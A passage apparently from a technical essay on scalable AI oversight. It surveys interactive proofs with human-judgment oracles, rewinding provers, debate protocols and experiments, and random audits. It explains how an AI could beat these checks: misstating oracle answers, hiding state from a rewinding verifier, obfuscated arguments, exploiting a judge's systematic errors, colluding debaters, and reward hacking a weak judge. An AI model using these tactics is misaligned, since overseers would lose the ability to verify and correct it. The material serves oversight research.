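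In 2008, Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum published a protocol for honest provers without unlimited computing power, whom they called muggles. The full version, *Delegating Computation* (2017), gives the example of SETI@home, which used volunteers' computers to search radio-telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. A dishonest volunteer could report that a batch of data contained no signals, so the project's server needs a way to check such reports that takes much less work than repeating the search.

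The protocol treats the computation as a circuit of simple operations arranged in layers, each of which takes its inputs from the layer below. The prover states the output. The verifier uses the sum-check protocol to reduce this claim to a claim about the layer below, and repeats this for each layer until it reaches a claim about the input, which it can check directly. If the stated output is wrong, the prover will almost certainly end up making a false claim about the input.

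The verifier's work grows in proportion to the input's length, and also with the number of layers and the logarithm of the number of operations. The base-2 logarithm of a trillion is only about 40. The verifier therefore saves a lot of work on computations that many processors could share, but little or nothing if each step must wait for the previous one. The honest prover's work is polynomial in the size of the circuit. Theorists call such a proof doubly efficient because both parties can carry it out. Soundness holds even against dishonest provers with unlimited computing power.

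Somebody must first write the computation as a circuit, and the circuit must have a short description because the verifier doesn't have time to read a trillion operations. Writing the circuit requires predicting its consequences, just as writing a specification does.

### Computations that consult a person

Nobody can write down a lawyer's judgment as a circuit, so theorists represent it as an oracle, a function that the parties can query but not inspect. A large database can also serve as an oracle. The sum-check method does not relativize, meaning that it can fail when the computation queries an arbitrary oracle.

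Suppose a contract has four clauses, labelled (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Let f(x, y) be 1 if the lawyer objects to clause (x, y) and 0 otherwise. An AI claims that the lawyer would object to none of the clauses, which means that the four values of f sum to zero. At the end of the sum-check protocol, the verifier would have to evaluate f at a random point such as (10, 4), but the contract has no clause (10, 4) for the lawyer to read. The value there is still defined, because exactly one polynomial of the form a + bx + cy + dxy fits the lawyer's four judgments. But to calculate it, the verifier would generally need all four judgments, and could then just add them up. The same problem arises with a million clauses.

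A cleverer protocol can't avoid this problem in general. In 1994 Richard Chang and colleagues proved that IP and PSPACE almost certainly differ when the parties share an oracle that gives random answers. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute has argued that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) starts from this view. This requirement seems too strong for claims about what a program computes, which may not involve human judgment, but it is right for tasks like reviewing a contract.

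One response is to add a second prover who argues against the first, as in debate, but the proofs about debate assume that one of the two is truthful. Chen and colleagues wanted to use a single prover without assuming it is truthful, but they could not do this for every computation. For example, if the output is whether the lawyer objected to an odd or an even number of clauses, a single false answer changes the output, so the verifier would have to check every answer with the lawyer.

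### Outputs that survive some wrong answers

Chen and colleagues therefore restrict their main results to robust computations. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose a company has 10,000 complaints and wants to know whether a human reviewer would consider more than half of them justified. If the reviewer would uphold 6,000, the answer is yes, and an AI that wants to report "no" must falsify at least 1,000 judgments. If the verifier asks the reviewer to judge 50 randomly chosen complaints, the chance of missing every false judgment is at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Fifty checks would still be enough for ten million complaints with the same share upheld.

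These spot checks work only if the AI can't change its answers after learning which ones the verifier will check. The verifier also needs to know that the computation really gives the stated output when it uses the AI's list of answers. In one of their protocols, Chen and colleagues meet both requirements with cryptography:

1. The prover runs the computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer. It uses a hash function to compress the list into a short code, which it sends to the verifier.
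2. The prover gives a cryptographic proof that it knows a list that matches this code and leads to the stated output.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, with evidence that they belong to the list behind the code, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle.

If ε is 10%, the verifier checks 20 entries, and the chance of missing every lie is at most 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Repeating the protocol lowers that chance further.

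A prover that could find two lists with the same code could show the verifier whichever entries suited it. The guarantee therefore assumes that the prover lacks the computing power to find two such lists. Theorists call this computational soundness, as opposed to statistical soundness, which holds against provers with unlimited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give protocols with statistical soundness, but these require more work from the verifier, because one term in its running time grows with ε times the number of oracle answers, which is about 1,000 in the complaints example.

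Another of their protocols doesn't require robustness. It applies when the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, and the verifier queries it only once, at a random point. A database can be turned into such a polynomial. A computer holding the data can evaluate the polynomial at any point, but a human reviewer can't, for the same reason that the lawyer can't read clause (10, 4).

How useful the results are for oversight depends on how many tasks are robust. Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural assumption for human judgment, because people make mistakes and an output that depends on a few of their answers doesn't mean much. They suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. They leave identifying realistic tasks that qualify to future work.

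The paper's opening example, a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct, does not seem to qualify. Suppose five lawyers judge each of 2,000 passages, and all five would object to one passage that ruins the contract. The AI needs to falsify only three of the 10,000 judgments to make it look as if a majority approves that passage. A verifier who checked 300 random judgments would have about a 9% chance of catching any of these lies. Spot checks can establish that most of a contract is acceptable, but they are a poor way to find a single flaw.

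The verifier must also have a description of the computation, including which judgments to ask for and how to combine them. If nobody knows how to do the task, the overseer has no such description, and Chen and colleagues list this case as an open problem.

### Rewinding the prover

Cryptography is unnecessary if the verifier controls the computer that runs the AI prover. The verifier can save the prover's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another question, so the prover has no memory of the first. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) calls this a rewindable interactive proof. It resembles questioning two suspects in separate rooms. Since 1988, theorists have studied proofs of that kind, with several provers who can't communicate.

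In this protocol, the AI first runs the computation and records every step, including the oracle's answers. It encodes this record so that changing even one entry would change a large share of the encoded text. The verifier then saves the AI's state and restores that state whenever it reads part of the text. Because each reply can depend only on the saved state and the current question, the AI's replies are the same as if it had written the whole text down before the verifier asked anything.

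The verifier reads a few positions to check that the steps follow from the recorded oracle answers. It then checks about 1.8/ε of those answers, chosen at random, with the oracle. This takes 18 queries for a computation that tolerates 10% wrong answers. One run accepts a false output with probability at most 1/3, and 26 runs reduce this to less than one in a trillion. The honest prover's work is roughly proportional to the size of the computation. The verifier must process the circuit once in advance, but can reuse the result for any number of inputs.

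As Guan and colleagues emphasise, the guarantee fails if the AI can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind. For example, an AI that can write to a shared disk or send a message to another program could keep a record of each question. The saved state also has to include any random numbers the AI uses. The guarantee no longer depends on the AI's computing power, but it does depend on another limit on what the AI can do, which is that it can't get information out of the saved state. An overseer can enforce this limit more easily for a model answering questions on an isolated machine than for an agent that needs the internet to do its work.

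Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that guesses the digit in an image from only six pixels. It was right for 59.4% of random sets of six pixels. Each computation ran the classifier on many such sets from one image and checked whether most of its guesses matched a given digit. The largest computation used 2²⁶ sets, or about 67 million.

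The verifier made a median of about 76 oracle queries, whether the computation used 256 sets or 67 million. The number hardly changed because the computations could typically tolerate about 31% wrong answers at every size. If a prover has to falsify more than 31% of the answers, the probability that 77 random checks all miss the false ones is at most 0.69⁷⁷, less than one in a trillion.

With fewer than about seven million sets, the verifier took longer than running the computation. With 67 million, the verifier took about an eighth as long as the computation, and the prover took about 60 times as long. In these tests, the classifier's answers came from a table prepared in advance. If each answer required a large model or a person, the verifier would be faster than running the computation at much smaller sizes, because the time would depend mostly on the number of queries.

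The experiment measured the resources the protocol used with honest provers, and the protection against dishonest ones comes from the proof. Guan and colleagues chose 50 images for which the computation was robust, and they didn't count the resources needed to save and restore the prover, which could be considerable for a large model. They also point out that the verifier didn't need a prover for this task, since it could have estimated the majority from about as many random sets. The same is true of the complaints example. The protocol is useful when the computation does more than count the answers, such as using earlier answers to choose later questions.

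A second experiment compared rewinding with Flock, a recent cryptographic proof system for ordinary computations without an oracle. The prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster with rewinding, partly because the verifier controls the prover and gives it only one attempt. A prover using Flock works alone and can keep trying until its hash function produces convenient challenges, so Flock needs a large margin of safety.

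Guan and colleagues also question whether it is wise to base oversight on cryptographic assumptions, since AI is subjecting those assumptions to closer scrutiny. They cite claimed AI refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which they describe as still under review. If the refutations are correct, an algorithm in another preprint solves the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem in subexponential time. The security of many digital signatures depends on that problem being hard.

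### Models trained to prove their answers

A model that gets 99% of test questions right may still be wrong about the question a user cares about. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Noga Amit, Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Rothblum proposed self-proving models, which are trained to prove each answer to a fixed verifier.

For example, a user might ask for the greatest common divisor of 15 and 21. The model outputs 3 along with the equation 3 × 15 − 2 × 21 = 3. The verifier confirms that the equation holds and that 3 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 15 and 21 also divides the left side, so it divides 3 and can't be larger than 3. This proof takes a single message, but a model can also learn to answer a verifier's questions over several rounds.

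According to Chen and colleagues, self-proving models have the usual soundness guarantee, but their completeness holds only on average over a distribution of questions. A badly trained model will often fail to convince the verifier and leave the user without an answer, but it will mislead the user with no more than the small probability that soundness allows. To expect the model to be useful, the user has to predict that new questions will resemble the ones in testing, but the protection against false answers doesn't depend on that prediction. The approach works only for questions that already have an interactive proof.

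### A human verifier who makes mistakes

The protocols so far assume that the verifier never miscalculates, and those of Chen and colleagues treat the human's judgments as correct by definition. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies what happens when a person questions a language model and sometimes makes mistakes while checking its answers.

In one of their examples, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser writes a list of 100 requirements, for instance that a certain speaker's two sessions don't overlap. In each round, the organiser picks one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. A schedule that violates only one requirement passes a correct check with probability q = 0.99. If the organiser carries out each check correctly with probability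 at least c, the schedule passes a round with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q).

For c = 0.9, this is 0.991. The organiser rejects the schedule as soon as it fails a check, and accepts it once it has passed enough checks to reduce the product of these bounds to a chosen level, such as 5%. Zhang and colleagues prove that, at the 5% level, the organiser accepts a false claim with probability at most 5%, however the model adapts its answers.

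In this case, the organiser needs 332 checks. A correct schedule has to pass all of them, and the chance that the organiser makes no mistake could be as low as 0.9³³², which is practically zero. The theorem therefore doesn't usefully guarantee that the organiser will accept a correct schedule. The organiser would do better to go through the whole list twice, which takes 200 checks and misses a conflict at most 1% of the time. Random checks save work when a false claim would fail many of them, as in Freivalds' check of a matrix product.

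Zhang and colleagues use matrix multiplication to show how small checks can help a person who makes mistakes. They compare two methods that take the same amount of effort. A person who multiplies the matrices directly gets the right answer with probability 93.8%, so the chance of accepting a wrong product could be as high as 6.2%. With five rounds of Freivalds' check, that chance is at most 3.3%, and the person accepts a correct product at least 91.1% of the time. These figures depend on assumptions about how mentally demanding each task is. If direct multiplication were half as demanding as they assumed, it would also keep the chance of accepting a wrong product below 5%.

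They also ran simulations in which a second language model played the human's part. They instructed Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend a wrong answer to each of 198 graduate-level science questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned it. Haiku accepted 12 of the wrong answers. It accepted 18 when they also told Sonnet that it was dealing with a smaller model, though the difference could be due to chance.

Sonnet gave its own answers to 513 harder questions. Haiku accepted, unchanged, 32% of the answers that were initially wrong and 25% of those that were initially right. Haiku chose its own questions instead of following the protocol, so the 5% guarantee doesn't apply. The results suggest that unstructured questioning can fail badly when the verifier knows too little about the subject.

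The simulations involved no people, so nobody yet knows how reliably humans could carry out the protocol. The guarantee requires the bound on human error to hold against every prover, so measuring people's average accuracy would not be enough. A model could arrange accurate answers so that they are unusually hard to check. Anyone relying on the protocol therefore has to set a limit on how much a model can confuse the person checking its work, and that limit may be different for a more capable model.

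## Debate between two AI systems

An overseer who spot-checks a long contract will probably miss a single bad passage, but someone who knows which passage is bad can point to it. Debate gives this job to a second AI system. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two systems to argue against each other in a zero-sum game in front of a human judge. Both systems see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. The judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

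In one example, the question is where to go on vacation. One system suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither system expects to change the judge's mind with another statement. The judge doesn't have to consider everything that matters in choosing a vacation, because the debate follows a single line of argument.

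Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a superhuman program has chosen a good move. But without predicting any moves, the novice can ask a second copy of the program to reply, let the two play to the end, and count the score.

### Settling a sum with one receipt

Suppose an AI system reports that a charity's 1,024 payments add up to £51,300, and a second system says that the total is £51,200. Call the first system the defender and the second the critic. The judge has the receipts but no time to add them up. The debate goes as follows:

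1. The defender states the sum of the first 512 payments, £25,700, and the sum of the last 512, £25,600. The judge checks that these add up to £51,300.
2. The critic picks the half whose sum it disputes, in this case the first.
3. The defender splits those 512 payments into two groups of 256 and states a sum for each, and the critic again picks one.
4. After ten halvings, only payment 300 is left. The defender says it was £150, the critic says it was £50, and the judge looks at the receipt.

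If the defender's total is false, at least one of the two smaller sums must be false too, so a critic that can add can always pick a false one. If the total is true, the defender can give true sums at every stage, and the last receipt will match the defender's number whatever the critic picks. The judge does ten additions and looks up one number, and even a trillion payments would take only 40 halvings.

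This is possible because the critic knows which payments the defender misstated. If payment 300 is the only one, a judge who picked halves at random would reach it on average once in 1,024 attempts.

### DEBATE = PSPACE

Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect play, a debate can settle any question in PSPACE with a judge that works only in polynomial time. Halving works for these questions too. A computation that uses a polynomial amount of memory might take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, but its memory contents at any moment are short enough to write down. The defender states what the memory holds at the end and at the halfway point, and the critic picks the half that contains a mistake. After 100 halvings they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

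Conversely, a computer with polynomial memory can work out who would win any debate of polynomial length by going through the possible debates one at a time and reusing the same memory. The class of questions that debate can settle, called DEBATE, is therefore exactly PSPACE.

A judge can settle fewer questions with a shorter debate. If one system makes a single statement and the other does not reply, the judge can settle questions in NP, with the statement as the certificate. If the other system may reply once, the judge can also settle whether there is a statement x that survives every reply y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the question.

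The sum-check method covers the same class of problems with a single prover, but it can fail when the computation consults an oracle, such as a lawyer judging the clauses of a contract. In a debate about the contract, the critic names one clause and the lawyer reads it. The proof that debate works does not depend on how the lawyer reaches a judgment, so it relativizes, meaning that it holds for every oracle.

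### What the debaters have to want

The theorem assumes that both systems try to win. If the critic in the charity example deliberately disputes the half with the correct sum, the judge will see a correct receipt and accept a false total. The overseer therefore has to assume that at least one of the systems will argue for the truth or, as Guan and colleagues put it, that the verifier has one of the powerful systems on its side.

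The overseer doesn't need to know which payment the critic will dispute, but must assume that the critic would rather win than help the defender. Training rewards the critic for winning, which gives some reason to believe this. But a system trained to win may have learned to pursue something else, and two copies of the same system could share a goal that matters more to them than winning.

For debate to work, wanting to win must also lead both systems to be honest. Irving and colleagues base their hope that it will on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, both systems do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

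Once a system has been trained through debate, it can answer questions without one. This saves effort, but users have to assume that the system will still be honest when no critic is there to contradict it.

The defender can also exploit the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge would misread the £50 on receipt 300 as £150. A defender that knows this can win with a false total, even though the judge would read the other 1,023 receipts correctly. An accuracy of 99.9% doesn't protect the judge, because the defender chooses where to lie. Random mistakes do less harm, since asking several judges would average them out.

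According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris and colleagues have shown in theory that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries may reduce the risk. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the verdict is correct, a debater can choose, from the arguments that would win, one that also influences the judge on some other matter.

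### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes 2020 tests of debate with people as judges and debaters, many on physics questions. They found remedies for several dishonest tactics. One tactic was to say something ambiguous and later claim whichever meaning was convenient. They countered it with cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute.

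Researchers studying debate found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal flaw that neither side can locate. For example, a dishonest defender might claim that a 617-digit number is prime when it is the product of two secret primes. The defender argues that the number has no factors in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. The critic can run a fast test showing that the number isn't prime, so it knows that one of these claims is false, but it would have to factor the number to find out which. The defender can keep splitting each range in the same way, so a critic that guesses would have to choose the correct half about a thousand times in a row.

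Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is hard and that the critic's silence therefore proves nothing. Arguments about physics are harder to judge. Barnes and Christiano describe how a debater could defend a false answer in such a case. The debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the claim is true and that it supports the answer, then does the same with more claims. Some of the claims will be false, but neither debater knows which.

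Suppose an argument in a debate has 1,000 steps and exactly one is wrong, but the critic doesn't know which. The critic can say only that each step has a 0.1% chance of being the wrong one, and a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument of the same length. A judge who checks one step will find it correct every time in the sound argument and 99.9% of the time in the flawed one. To have a 95% chance of finding the flaw, the judge would have to check 950 steps, so the debate would save the judge little work.

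Barnes and Christiano mapped two of the honest arguments from the experiments, and each already had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument filled in. The largest disagreement about any of the final claims was whether it was almost certain or 96% likely. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

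They concluded that debate can establish a conclusion only if the argument for it is small enough for someone to find any flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it contains many flaws. They believe many important decisions have no such argument to support them. Experts can often be justifiably confident in an answer without being able to write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check.

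A critic that wants to win may still be unable to find the flaw. The overseer therefore also needs a capability bound, meaning that the defender can't build arguments with flaws the critic can't find. Chen and colleagues list equal ability among the assumptions of debate that may be unrealistic.

### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol in which the defender produces a complete step-by-step record of its work, the critic names one step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest side does an amount of work roughly proportional to the length of the record, and wins even if the other side has unlimited computing power. The judge needs a fixed number of human judgments, however long the record is.

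The dishonest argument about the 617-digit number fails under these rules because the defender would have to try every possible factor to write it out in full, and there are far too many. The true claim that the number isn't prime needs only a record of the fast test. If a contract has 2,000 passages and one is bad, the critic can read them all and point out the bad one, assuming it can tell what the human judge would think of each passage.

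Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover questions on which people disagree. Suppose an AI reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn must leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. The defender estimates that 75% of people would say a certain study has such a flaw. If the critic disputes the estimate, the judge asks many people, and the defender wins if the result is close enough to 75%.

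The number of human judgments needed grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the final result is to these estimates. It does not depend directly on the length of the record. If every estimate is off by at most one percentage point, the probability of a given result changes by at most about K points. With the constants in the published protocol, K = 1 already requires about 20 million judgments of the disputed step, though a more careful analysis might reduce this number.

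The main limitation is that somebody must be able to write out the argument in a form people can check. For a large program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version people can check may be too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is short.

### Asking the critic for probabilities

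In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) return to debates that explore only part of an argument. They no longer ask the critic to find the flaw. In their protocol, the defender becomes the prover and the critic becomes the estimator:

1. The prover divides its claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator states how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
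3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They continue with that subclaim in the same way, until they reach one that a human can judge.

The prover earns points for correctly naming the direction of the estimator's error, and earns more for larger errors. It loses points if it names the wrong direction. It also earns points for catching an inconsistency in the estimator's answers from one round to the next.

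In the earlier example, an argument with 1,000 steps and one unknown flaw is divided into ten parts, each with ten smaller parts of ten steps. The estimator treats exactly one of the ten parts as false, with each equally likely to be the false one. This gives each part a 90% chance of being true and is consistent with the estimator's judgment that the conclusion is false. Two rounds later, it gives a single step a 99.9% chance of being true. If the prover disputes this as too low, it gains 0.001 points if the step is correct and loses 0.999 points if the step is flawed. Because 999 of the 1,000 steps are correct, the prover gains nothing on average, so a dishonest prover no longer benefits from an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

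The estimator could give the same probabilities for a sound argument, and the honest prover would then gain only 0.001 points per debate. To be sure of a useful reward, the honest prover needs an argument that still holds when one step fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. An argument whose conclusion requires all ten of its subclaims to be true has ρ = 10, because ten separate 1% risks can add up to 10%.

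A majority can be much more stable. Suppose we conclude that a drug works if more than half of 60 studies support it, and 40 do. At least ten of those 40 would have to be wrong to change the conclusion. If each is wrong with probability ε, the average number of wrong ones is 40ε, so the chance that ten or more are wrong is at most 40ε/10 = 4ε, which gives ρ = 4. If only 31 studies supported the drug, a single error would change the conclusion and ρ would be 31.

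Only the honest prover needs a stable argument. The protocol may reject a true claim that has no stable argument, but a prover can't use an unstable argument to get false claims accepted on average. This suits an overseer who would rather lose a good answer than accept a bad one. But the estimator's work grows with 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each stage. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion.

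The theorem is also weaker than a worst-case guarantee for each question. For every strategy the prover might adopt, some estimator of limited size does well on average over a set of questions, but it may have to be tailored to that prover. The overseer has to assume that training will find this estimator. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the definition of stability in the paper's first version.

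### Random challenges to stable arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger guarantees for the same class of stable arguments. The defender states which subclaims are true. The critic then either picks one subclaim to examine further or shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case the defender loses.

If the defender says that 40 of the 60 studies support the drug when at most 30 do, at least ten of its 40 claims are false. A critic that picks one of them at random has at least a 1/4 chance of picking a false one. If each study's reliability depends on 60 further claims of the same sort, and so on for three levels, the chance of ending at a false claim is at least (1/4)³ = 1/64. After 300 repetitions, the critic has a more than 99% chance of having caught the defender, and this takes 300 human judgments,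 compared with 216,000 to check every claim at the bottom level.

Honest play now does well on every question and against every opponent, so nobody needs to tailor the critic to the defender. The critic also doesn't need to know where the lies are. In a case this simple, an overseer could make the random choices without a second AI and drop the assumption that one of the debaters is truthful. Debate then works much like Chen and colleagues' spot checks of robust computations and has the same weakness. If a single bad passage would ruin a contract, an argument about that contract is as sensitive as an argument can be, so random challenges save no work.

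Li and colleagues proved that this limit is unavoidable if the method treats human judgment as an oracle. When the best available argument has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, any such method needs on the order of ρᵈ queries. A method that needs fewer queries would have to use some knowledge of how people make judgments.

### Debate against a single advisor

In the first debate experiment, Irving and colleagues used a classifier that identified digits from six pixels as the judge. Guan and colleagues later used the same classifier as their oracle. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose which pixels to reveal. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%.

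Later researchers mostly used written arguments, and compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single advisor argues for one answer. According to Carro and colleagues' review, Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges in the same situation. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) let judges see everything the debaters saw, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judges answer directly. Some of the earlier gains may therefore have come from debaters quoting useful passages.

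*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps a judge who can see everything. A stronger model solved programming problems or logic puzzles, and a weaker one judged whether its solution was correct. In consultancy, the stronger model also defended its solution. In debate, a critic could agree or disagree with it. Judges received a score from 0 to 100 for how well they recognised both right and wrong solutions.

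| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in score with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes could easily be due to chance. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but an overseer could check for both conditions before relying on a debate. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds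 of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

Carro and colleagues tested debate in experiments with 507 people. The questions concerned ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who heard from a single advisor, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

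Debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but readers still chose the wrong statement about 42% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence or a similar measure, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. When similar AI judges discussed a case as a panel, judges in the minority abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. In diverse panels, they abandoned wrong answers more often. Adding judges who share the same weaknesses may therefore make an error worse.

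### Training with debate

The debaters in these experiments had no chance to learn what fools the judge. They can learn this in training, where they are rewarded whenever they persuade the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

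When the model submitted solutions to the judge without debate, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Training the same model both to solve problems and to criticise solutions kept the judge reliable for much longer, and the model kept its accuracy. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Staying near the peak matters more than the two extra points, because an overseer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

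These results required a limit on the length of the critiques. Without one, the critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but also stopped the critic from explaining complicated objections. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They also describe similar experiments by Wells and colleagues, in which the model's accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

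Kenton and colleagues also used prompts to make the model misaligned at the start of training. Training still improved its accuracy, and more with debate than without. This modestly supports the incentive assumption, since rewards overcame a goal that came from a prompt. A goal that the model had acquired in earlier training, and had reason to hide, might be harder to overcome.

### Larger gaps in ability

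In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how oversight changes as the gap in general ability between the overseer and the overseen system grows. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent can expect to score about 91% of the points. They had language models play four games between an overseer and a system trying to defeat oversight, and fitted curves relating success in each game to general ability.

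More capable models were better judges of debates but not more successful debaters, because each debater faced an opponent of equal skill. On one of the four sets of questions, however, more capable models were barely better judges. In a game about hidden flaws in code, greater ability helped the attacker much more than the inspector.

Engels and colleagues used the curves to estimate the success of a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. With a total gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, they estimated the following chances that every step would succeed:

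| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players look for a secret enemy | 13.5% |
| Finding backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| Preventing a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The comparison makes debate look better than it is, because a judge choosing between two answers would be right half the time by guessing. The estimates fall further when the overseen system is stronger. They also depend on the assumption that the debaters really oppose each other, but Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

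## Judging and rewarding results after the fact

An overseer can sometimes judge an action by its result, without following an argument about it. In a debate, by contrast, the judge has to follow the argument, and a strong debater may be able to exploit the judge's mistakes. A family can find out whether a new roof leaks without understanding the builder's calculations. Once it has rained, they can pay the builder, demand repairs or hire someone else next time. This kind of oversight doesn't require predicting actions, because the overseer judges them only after they are over. It does require that the family can tolerate a leak and will notice one.

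### Random audits

Suppose an AI system translates 100,000 product descriptions for an online shop, and the owner checks k of them, chosen at random. If a fraction f of the translations are bad, each check misses with probability 1 − f, so the owner finds at least one bad translation with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 1% of a system's translations are bad, checking 300 at random will find at least one bad translation about 95% of the time. This holds whichever translations are bad, so the owner doesn't have to guess where the system is likely to go wrong. As with Chen and colleagues' spot checks, the system must finish the work before the owner draws the sample.

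The same 300 checks are nearly useless for catching rare errors. If one translation in a million is bad, the chance of finding a bad one is about 0.03%.

The formula counts only the errors the owner recognises. If the owner overlooks half of the bad translations, 300 checks succeed about 78% of the time instead of 95%. If the system has learned to make only errors the owner always overlooks, no number of checks will help.

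Audits can also discourage bad work. Suppose a contractor saves £10 by skimping on a job, and the client inspects one job in twenty. A fine of more than £200 makes skimping unprofitable on average. The client doesn't need to predict which jobs the contractor will skimp on, but must assume that the contractor cares about money. If the contractor skimps anyway, the client will discover it, on average, only at the twentieth bad job.

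### Correcting mistakes as they appear

In *Low Stakes Alignment*, Paul Christiano describes when an overseer can accept such delays. In a low-stakes setting, "we care very little about any small number of decisions", and only the average over a long period matters. The overseer can then let the system make mistakes and correct it afterwards.

Theorists who study learning from a stream of results have calculated how little these mistakes need to cost. Suppose a courier firm has ten route-planning programs and follows one of them for each delivery. Afterwards it uses traffic records to work out how each program's route would have done, and gives each a loss between 0 (the best possible) and 1 (the worst possible). The firm proceeds as follows:

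1. Every program starts with a weight of 1.
2. For each delivery, the firm picks a program at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. After the delivery, it multiplies each program's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small number. With η = 0.043, a program with the worst possible loss forfeits about 4% of its weight.

Let N be the number of programs, T the number of deliveries, L the firm's average total loss, and L* the total loss of the program that turns out best. The combined weight starts at N. A standard inequality shows that each delivery multiplies it by at most e^(−η × average loss + η²/8), where the average is over the firm's random choice. The best program's weight ends at e^(−ηL*), and the combined weight can't be less than that, so

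e^(−ηL*) ≤ N e^(−ηL + η²T/8).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), and then

L − L* ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

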